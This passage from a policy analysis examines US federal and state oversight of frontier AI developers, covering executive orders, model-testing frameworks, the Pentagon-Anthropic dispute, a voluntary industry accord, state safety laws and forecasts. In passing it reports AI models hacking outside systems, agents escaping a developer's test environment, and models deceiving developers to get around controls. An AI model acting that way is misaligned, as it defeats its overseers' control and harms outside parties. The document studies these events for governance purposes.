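Agencies' own accounts often combine these explanations. In a 2022 survey that GAO cites in its privacy report, privacy officials at 20 of the 24 largest agencies said they had difficulty applying privacy rules to new technologies such as AI. Thirteen of the 20 attributed this to a lack of federal guidance or a lack of expertise, which GAO reports as a single figure. A shortage of experts also makes vague orders harder to follow, because an expert can often work out what a vague rule requires, while a beginner may need step-by-step instructions. Lawrence and colleagues likewise wrote that vague mandates compounded the lack of capacity.

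Unclear orders can themselves come from conflicting goals. Drafters who want both speed and safety but do not want to rank them write phrases such as "where practicable" and leave the choice to each agency. Clearer wording would force someone at OMB or the White House to decide which goal takes priority. That may be why GAO's requests for detail often go unanswered, though OMB rarely explains why it does not respond.

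Biber's remedies also depend on adequate staff and clear orders. He suggested having a second agency comment on the first agency's decisions or hold the power to block them, but the second agency would need its own staff and a definition clear enough to prove the first one wrong. In one of his examples, other agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service when a project might harm endangered species, and outside groups can sue to enforce the result. OMB ruled out that kind of lawsuit for its AI memorandum, so only OMB or an inspector general is left to check agencies. The Small Business Administration's inspector general did this when it challenged the agency's view that a fraud model was not high-impact.

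Agencies partly choose how they staff AI work. Congress sets budgets, but most agencies did not ask for money specifically for AI in 2025, and none had to give the chief AI officer's job to someone who already had another job. An agency that considered testing essential could have moved people to it from other work, as Veterans Affairs may have done. An apparent staff shortage in the AI office can therefore reflect the agency leaders' priorities.

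The same is true of the whole executive branch after February 2025. GAO counted the shortage of AI skills as one of the two challenges that OMB's guidance had fully addressed, because the guidance encourages agencies to recruit and train people, but it added that this would help only if agencies carried it out. A separate presidential order limited most hiring. For agencies under that limit, too few staff and conflicting goals are largely the same problem, because one of the president's instructions causes the shortage, which makes another harder to follow.

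## How have orders aimed at frontier AI developers been carried out?

Presidents Biden and Trump have told agencies not only how to use AI but also how to deal with the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Biden made these companies report to the Commerce Department, but Trump revoked Biden's order before Commerce had finished the rule that would have made the reports routine. Trump's order of June 2026 asks companies to volunteer their models for government testing. Officials say they designed the testing scheme on time, but they have not made its terms public.

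When speed conflicted with safety or openness, officials chose speed in most decisions. The clearest exceptions both involve the AI company Anthropic. The administration made the company suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and the Pentagon excluded it as a supplier rather than accept its limits on military use. Officials usually described their choices as a balance, so the table ranks the goals by what each decision changed.

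| Date | Decision | Goal that prevailed | Goal that gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden requires reports on the largest models | Safety | Freedom from regulation |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes that order | Speed | Oversight of developers |
| Early 2026 | The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Government control over use | A supplier's safety limits, and access to its models |
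| May 2026 | President Trump cancels an order with a 90-day review | Speed | Security testing |
| June 2026 | He signs a version with a voluntary review of up to 30 days | Speed, with some security testing | A longer review |
| By July 2026 | Officials make Anthropic suspend access to a model | Security | Speed |
| August 2026 | The White House keeps its testing framework private | Secrecy | Disclosure |
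| September 2026 | Six companies sign a voluntary accord | Speed | Binding rules |

### Reports to the Commerce Department

Section 4.2 of President Biden's EO 14110 (available on govinfo) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from two groups. Companies training, or planning to train, a model above a set size had to report on that work, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

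President Biden set temporary thresholds until Commerce could define better ones. They covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if they learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. They also covered clusters with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second and fast enough connections between machines. A cluster running at that peak would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to train a model at the general threshold. Real clusters run well below their peak, so a month is more realistic.

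A threshold based on computing is useful because a company knows before training whether it will cross it. But the threshold is a poor guide to danger, because better methods and data can make a smaller model more capable than a larger one.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from industry for national defense. The order required companies to report but did not give the government power to stop a release because of what a report contained. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the law to compel reports from developers. Commerce did not publish the reports, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies reported or what officials did with the information.

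In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies above the thresholds would have reported their plans for the next six months and answered follow-up questions. The bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked EO 14110 on January 20, 2025.

The bureau took more than ten months to propose the rule, which left about four months to finish it before the order was revoked. A final rule would probably have kept the reports going for some time after that, because an agency usually has to go through another round of public notice to repeal one.

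President Trump later gave his reasons in his order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which credited his administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that its predecessor had placed on AI developers. No federal reporting duty has replaced Biden's, although a few states have passed their own.

### The testing institute

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). EO 14110 did not create the institute, so revoking the order did not close it.

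In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier company. The institute still published results from tests it ran on both companies' models with its British counterpart in late 2024. ExecutiveGov reported that the institute also formed a taskforce, TRAINS, that brought in specialists from several departments to study AI risks to national security.

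In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had advanced for too long "under the guise of national security". The new name dropped "safety", but the center kept testing models. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

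The voluntary agreements lasted longer than the compulsory reports. They needed no regulation, and companies benefited because government testers could find flaws before criminals did. However, a company can decline to sign one. In June 2026 the White House was still pressing Meta to join the reviews, which OpenAI, Google and others had already accepted (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

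### The signing that President Trump cancelled

By then the administration had moved toward testing. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* called the June order a major change from its earlier hands-off approach. The article traced the original draft partly to Anthropic's release of Mythos, a model the company considered too dangerous to offer to the public.

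President Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but called off the ceremony hours before it was due to start. The draft, which Politico published the next day, asked developers for 90 days of access to their most capable models, according to PPC Land. R&D World reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had phoned Trump to argue that a 90-day review would slow American labs in their race with China. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build large models, and Sacks is a venture capitalist who had been the president's AI adviser.

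The president gave a similar explanation in public. He told reporters he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", meaning the US lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He also said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*).

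The president signed the replacement, EO 14409, in private on June 2. It cut the review window from 90 days to 30 and ruled out any licensing requirement, according to Defense One (2026). It kept much of the rest, including a plan for a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate repairs to software flaws that AI finds.

According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), the White House presented the order as a balance between innovation and national security and contrasted its work "hand-in-hand with American industry" with a top-down Biden policy. The contrast is fair as far as compulsion goes. But the balance changed after three people with an interest in the outcome called the president, and there is no comparable record of who argued for keeping the 90 days.

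### How EO 14409 works

Under the order, the government first builds a classified set of tests for how well an AI model can hack, and sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

Developers can then ask whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to fix weaknesses in their own systems.

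News reports often described this as 30 days before public release. The text counts the period back from release to the trusted partners, who get the model early, so the government could see a model more than 30 days before the public does. But "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply with the wording.

| | EO 14110 (2023) | EO 14409 (2026) |
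|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| What brings a model into scope | A public figure for computing used in training | A classified test of hacking ability |
| What the government gets | Information, including developers' own test results | Access to the model |
| Who leads | Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency |
| Can the government block a release under the order? | No | No |

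As PPC Land observed, both orders are meant to give the government a view of powerful models before the public gets them. President Biden could require developers to submit reports but did not ask for the models themselves. President Trump's order asks for the models, but developers can refuse. If they cooperate, the newer order gives officials better evidence, since they can test a model without relying on the developer's account.

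EO 14409 is also narrower. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI does test for biological risks. The Congressional Research Service described the narrower scope as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security. It said the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks.

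The order is voluntary, but AI developers are under pressure to cooperate. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed to the substantial government machinery behind it. The companies also want federal contracts. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Officials did this outside the order's voluntary process, so they seem willing to compel companies to act when they consider a model dangerous enough. The service suggested that Congress consider how such action affects companies' willingness to comply.

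### A deadline met, and terms withheld

Agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to set the classified threshold and design the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). If so, that is far better than OMB's record on its own AI memoranda. But this is the White House's account of its own work, as was the earlier claim that agencies had missed no deadlines under EO 14110, and outsiders have even less information to check this one against.

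Less is known about the order's other tasks. Five were due by July 2, including the clearinghouse and binding directives to strengthen the cyber defense of civilian agencies' computer systems. A week later, the Congressional Research Service listed the tasks and their due dates but did not report whether agencies had finished them. It noted that the order relies on existing money and that the Treasury Department, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested 2027 funds for it.

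The order directed agencies to design the framework "with AI developers". Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while Semafor reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on August 4. Both reports can be correct if the three labs saw a draft but not the final version. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia staff also attended the August 4 meetings and that companies without an invitation had to guess at the framework's contents.

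The White House had no plan to publish the framework. The president's order classified the hacking tests but not the framework, which covers matters including confidentiality, protection of trade secrets and the choice of trusted partners. Asked about this, the official said that leaving documents unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". Officials were therefore free to withhold the framework, but the answer gave no reason for doing so.

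Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a foreign intelligence service could learn from them which abilities American officials fear most. Publishing the rules on confidentiality or the criteria for trusted partners would cause neither problem.

Officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gave the instruction on national security grounds, according to ValueTheMarkets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. A year earlier, Lutnick had accused others of using national security as a cover for regulation. CAISI had been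 the only part of government publishing detailed tests of frontier models, so the public lost its main source of information about this work.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected to a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework" whose criteria and participants the public would not know. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. Their exclusion may be the most practical objection, because a small developer cannot volunteer for a process without knowing its terms, whereas Google can ask what they are.

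The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On October 9, there was still no public definition of a covered frontier model and no established criteria for trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It is unclear whether any model has gone through the framework.

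The federation also objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposed that government-funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI companies. However, they rely on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

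### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over the terms of use for its AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon refused any restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already directed the department, in his January 2026 AI strategy, to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

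The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Under federal law, this label is for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage or misuse, and it allows the government to exclude a company from contracts.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons. OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI do not cover national security systems, so a supplier's terms were one of the few outside limits on such uses. The Pentagon could answer that Congress and elected officials decide what the military may do, and that no commander can rely on a tool whose maker might withdraw it during an operation.

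Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had acted under two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

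The two rulings concern different laws, so they do not directly contradict each other. The California court looked at why the government had acted, and the appeals court accepted that the risk the government described was real. Both can be right, because officials can act from a bad motive and still be correct about a risk. Anthropic still needs to win both cases, because one valid designation is enough to keep it out of the contracts that designation covers.

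The administration changed its policy before the courts ruled. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In June, three days after EO 14409, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. It bars suppliers from disabling systems that troops depend on and directs defense and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models "without delay", according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Agencies must also end AI programs whose contracts contain company restrictions that the government has not authorized, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

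Control over use therefore took priority over speed and one kind of safety. The Pentagon shut out one of the few companies at the frontier while ordering faster adoption of frontier models. NSPM-11 requires systems to be reliable, controllable and lawful, but a supplier that may not disable a system would also find it harder to stop one that was malfunctioning. The military would have to notice the fault and shut the system down itself.

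### The September accord

On September 29, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page AI safety agreement, with President Trump at the White House. Leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI also signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as Washington's answer to an alarming run of safety failures, including OpenAI models hacking outside systems.

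The companies that signed the accord promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check whether they work, and a board committee to review reports from internal and external auditors, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They added that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that it can't be enforced in court.

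The president was open about his reasons, saying earlier that day that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology and describing AI as a race with China that has no second place. His vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

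The signers disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Rugaber and colleagues found that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Jia's doubt gained some support the same day, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. An outside auditor might make such warnings harder to dismiss, but only if someone other than those executives acts on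 the findings.

The executive order that President Trump signed that day directs federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. He also asked Congress to write the new term into law. The safety promises are all in the accord, which is not an order.

On October 4, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump had said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, and the task force reports to the president and his chief of staff. It is meant to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead in AI, and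 to protect Americans' interests. It will also consult consumers, religious groups, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

As described, the task force has no power to inspect a model or stop a release, much like the advisory groups that GAO counted in 2025. But its members have their own powers. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceptive practices, and it might have a case against a company that publicly promised safety controls it did not have.

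In December, the six companies in the accord agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Outsiders should be able to check whether each company names an auditor in time. They may learn much less about what the auditors find, because under the accord the reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

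## How far does this record predict oversight of frontier AI?

Most of the evidence so far concerns agencies governing their own AI. They did the things that outsiders could count, fell behind on testing, and sometimes removed a risk label just as it was about to create more work for them. Using this record to forecast oversight of frontier AI developers assumes that officials and companies will behave similarly when the AI belongs to a company. That assumption is reasonable for predicting where oversight will be weak. It is much less useful for predicting how strict oversight will be overall, which depends on elections and on whether something goes badly wrong.

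### What carries over

The record on self-classification applies most directly to frontier AI. An agency decides whether its own tool is high-impact, and that label means more work for the agency. State laws on frontier AI give developers a similar choice. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires them to report "critical safety incidents". According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), these include loss of control over a model and theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), if either causes death or bodily injury.

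By September 2026, AI agents had escaped from a developer's test environment and hacked another company in several cases, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). If nobody is hurt, such an event doesn't meet either of those definitions. California's SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either side of "materially", much as officials have argued over "principal basis", and the developer's own lawyer decides first.

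Experts are scarce in both settings. New York announced the first full-time hire for its AI oversight office on September 21, 2026, a little over three months before enforcement starts. He is a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. His experience is useful for a law that is mostly about filings, but the office will also need people who can judge whether a developer's test was sound.

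The pattern of presidents reversing their predecessors' policies applies only partly to frontier AI oversight, because some of the rules are state laws. President Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement by signing an order, but he cannot repeal a state law that way. In December 2025, however, he ordered the creation of an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy, Spangler reported.

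### What does not carry over

OMB had to supervise dozens of agencies with thousands of AI uses, while the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a security think tank, counts roughly five frontier labs. The agencies that most often ignored OMB were small and hardly watched, unlike any frontier lab. Each lab also has far more influence than a small commission, as the phone calls before the cancelled signing in May 2026 showed.

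Lawsuits also matter more for frontier AI. Almost nobody can sue an agency for ignoring OMB's AI memorandum, but a developer can sue its regulator, as Anthropic did, and a state attorney general can sue a developer. This should make companies more careful to meet clear duties than agencies were. It may also make vague duties harder to enforce, because a company with good lawyers will contest ambiguous wording.

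Much of the federal government's frontier AI testing is classified, and the record has almost nothing on the agencies that do it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the National Security Agency tests its own AI with great care or hardly at all.

The stakes are also higher with frontier AI. An error in a résumé tool can keep someone from getting a job, while New York's law covers events that kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion in damage. High stakes tend to get a president's attention, and agencies performed much better in 2024, when they had that attention.

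### Agencies that had to promote and police

Oversight of frontier AI would face the same goal conflict if the same officials had to both help AI companies and restrain them. The Commerce Department is already close to this position. Its testing center, CAISI, looks for dangers in the companies' models, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered the department to promote exports of American AI. The United States has combined these roles before, in three industries.

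In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private nuclear power and to keep it safe. In hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the commission's researchers testified that they doubted the evidence behind its rules on emergency cooling. Congress abolished the commission under the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and put research and promotion in a separate agency. In 1979, four years after the new regulator opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator.

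The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar pair of duties from 1958. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996 and killed 110 people, Congress removed the duty to promote air travel and made safety the agency's highest priority. The FAA continued to let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf.

That arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. According to a 2020 House Transportation Committee report, Boeing staff worried in 2013 that emphasizing one piece of flight-control software as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They presented it as part of an existing system. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

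Under FAA oversight, though, US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person. They became very safe while the FAA relied heavily on the companies it regulated, but the agency's worst lapse came where the company chose the label. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for AI rules modeled on the FAA's, and both parts of this history are relevant to that request.

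The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and enforced safety on the rigs. In 1991 it began asking companies to adopt safety management programs, but left them voluntary until October 2010. By then the Deepwater Horizon rig had exploded, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. The department split the service into three bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

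The Minerals Management Service both collected royalties from offshore drilling and regulated its safety, but it also had only about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. Either the conflict of goals or the shortage of staff would be expected to lead to much the same failure, and the same is true for AI safeguards.

All three agencies are famous because something went wrong. Agencies that combined promotion and policing without a disaster are left out, so the cases cannot show that the combination causes failure. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2017) directly challenged commentators who had blamed regulators with competing missions for the 2008 financial crisis, the Gulf spill and the Fukushima nuclear disaster.

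However, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), a study of many US federal agencies, found that those with more programs performed worse, largely because they more often had to take conflicting stances toward the same people or companies. This finding is compatible with Carrigan's book, since a second mission could lower an agency's usual performance without causing its worst failure. CAISI faces a similar conflict, because it needs developers' goodwill to get access to models that it may then have to criticize.

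### Drugs approved on deadline

Some plans for frontier AI limit how long government reviewers have. The June 2026 order allows up to 30 days. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI had not finished by the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology objected that such a rule "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

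The best evidence on review deadlines comes from medicines. A 1992 law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency agreed to target times for its decisions, from six months for urgent drugs to a year for most others. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs the agency approved in the two months before a deadline with the rest. The drugs approved close to the deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

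The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter acknowledged some, corrected them, added newer data and published the result, but said the FDA's records also had errors. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives both sets of figures. A severe safety problem here means a withdrawal or a "black-box" warning, the strongest warning on a US drug label.

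| | Approved close to the deadline | Other approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Severe safety problems, original study | 14 percent | 3 percent |
| Severe safety problems, corrected | 15 percent | 5 percent |
| Drugs in the corrected study, 1993 to 2005 | 88 | 226 |
| Approximate number with severe problems | 13 | 11 |

The correction reduced the difference in risk from almost fivefold to threefold. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, but it depends on very few drugs. If four of the 13 turned out to be errors, the rates would be about 10 percent and 5 percent, and chance could plausibly explain the difference.

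The deadline may not have caused the problems, either. Reviewers could have approved the straightforward drugs early and spent the whole period on the difficult ones, which were riskier to begin with. If haste is the cause, AI reviewers need more time or staff. But if the difficult cases are riskier to begin with, a review that runs to the last day is a useful warning, and officials should watch that model more closely after release.

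OpenAI's design would put more pressure on reviewers than the drug law does. The FDA can refuse a drug on the last day, and a drug does not go on sale because the agency misses its target date. Under OpenAI's plan, the model is released if the review is late, so a developer could gain by handing over its documents slowly.

### State laws and the proposals

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI. New York's covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in President Biden's order. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53 uses the same two thresholds and has applied since January 2026.

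New York can fine a company up to $1 million for one violation and $3 million for repeated ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The maximum first fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large, and a much smaller share for companies at the frontier, so any deterrent will have to come mostly from publicity. But incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, which limits the publicity.

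Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a federal law that would go much further. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the law would let the government block a commercial release, or training and use inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The government would have to follow a defined process to avoid arbitrary decisions. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. A company would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

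| Design | Status | What developers owe | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework; incident reports, usually within 15 days | The state, with legal protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Registration, published framework, quarterly risk assessments, incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office and a unit under the attorney general |
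| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual audits from 2028 | Independent auditors |
| OpenAI's proposal | Proposal | Testing before release | CAISI, which could not block a release |
| Amodei's proposal | Proposal | Risk assessments, testing, a waiting period | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company |

Amodei wants the federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" so that states can go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. The state laws are therefore likely to be the main test of these ideas for the next two years.

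### Five predictions

The probabilities in the table below are judgments, and a reader who weighs the record differently could reasonably change any of them by ten percentage points or more.

The large developers will almost certainly file on time. In 2024, all 24 of the largest agencies posted compliance plans even though they faced no penalty for failing to, and developers face fines and have lawyers to track deadlines. Filing on time is weak evidence of quality, since a published safety framework can lack detail, as many of the agencies' plans did.

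Developers will probably report few incidents. Agencies rarely sought waivers when they could simply decide that a system did not need the safeguards, and developers can similarly decide that an event was not "critical". A low count could also mean that few serious incidents occurred, but underreporting would be a more likely explanation if journalists or auditors uncovered events that developers had not reported. New York's office must publish annual reports on the safety of frontier models, which should give outsiders at least a total to compare with such findings.

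Outside auditors are more likely than the state offices to find substantive problems, at least at first. The only person known to have challenged a federal agency's classification after examining the system was an inspector general with access to the agency's managers. But auditors differ from inspectors general if the company picks and pays them. Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June to address this. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, it would bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developer and prevent "evaluator shopping" through a system for rating and assigning them. Illinois's audits will be much less useful if companies can choose the most lenient firm.

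Reviewers with a fixed review period will tend to use all of it. This prediction relies more on the drug study than on anything agencies did with AI. It applies only if a government sets such a period and publishes enough for outsiders to see when reviews end. The White House has so far kept its own framework private.

The prediction about reversal is the least certain. New presidents have revoked only one of the three main AI orders they inherited, and three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. The estimate is slightly above even odds because the parties are further apart on AI now than they were in 2021.

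| Prediction | Probability | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer clearly above New York's thresholds registers and publishes a framework by the end of January 2027 | 85 percent | One is more than a month late, or refuses and sues |
| New York and California each receive fewer than ten incident reports for 2027 | 75 percent | Either state counts ten or more |
| If a law lets developers release a model when a review window closes, most reviews end in the last quarter of the window | 70 percent | Reviewers regularly finish early, or stop the clock when they need longer |
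| Illinois's first audits find a developer breaking its own safety framework before any state office proves such a breach by its own testing | 60 percent | The first audits are all clean, or a state office gets there first |
| If a president from another party takes office in 2029, that president revokes or rewrites the June 2026 testing order within a year | 55 percent | The order is unchanged in January 2030 |

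Amodei's proposal would change some of these odds. Evaluators inside a company could see an incident before the company decides how to classify it. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating plant and rotates them after some years so that they do not grow too close to the operator. A power to block releases would also remove the advantage of stalling.

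The waiting period is more vulnerable because it applies only to a model "with significantly greater capabilities", and someone has to decide what is significant. A developer could avoid it by training several modest improvements in place of one large one. Once the period began, companies would probably comply, since officials could easily check whether they had waited 60 or 90 days. Lotz reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for models that advance the frontier, and so far Anthropic decides which models do.

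Even full compliance might gain less time than the proposal's supporters hope. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added the wait to a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two". The delay is short because a company would continue its research with its previous AI system, which is only slightly weaker. The result depends on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but the reasoning about the previous system would hold under most of them.

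### The case that the record predicts little

A skeptic has good reasons to discount most of this record, because OMB was asking agencies to restrain themselves, while a state attorney general would be restraining an AI company. She loses nothing when a model launches late, and fining a famous company brings her good publicity. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), which suggests that she expects credit for this work.

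The state office also sits inside the Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised reluctant banks. Narayan (2026) argued in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry confidential AI safety reports between states. OMB has neither advantage in its efforts to get agencies to fill in an inventory.

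Federal officials have also acted firmly when they thought a model was dangerous, as when they made Anthropic suspend access to one. That decision is arguably better evidence of how the government would treat a model that could cause a catastrophe than hundreds of empty fields about translation tools and chatbots.

The skeptic can also object, largely correctly, that the record is unnecessary for these predictions. Anyone who knew the history of drug and aircraft regulation could have guessed, without reading any AI inventories, that regulators would be short of experts and that companies would prefer the milder label. The prediction about review windows would be the same if no agency had ever used AI.

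These objections most weaken forecasts of how tough regulators will be. Competing duties could still distort regulators' work as the model of competing tasks describes, since fines for late filings, like launches, are easier to count than flaws found in a company's tests. But an office that collected many small fines and neglected the tests would still be tougher than OMB was.

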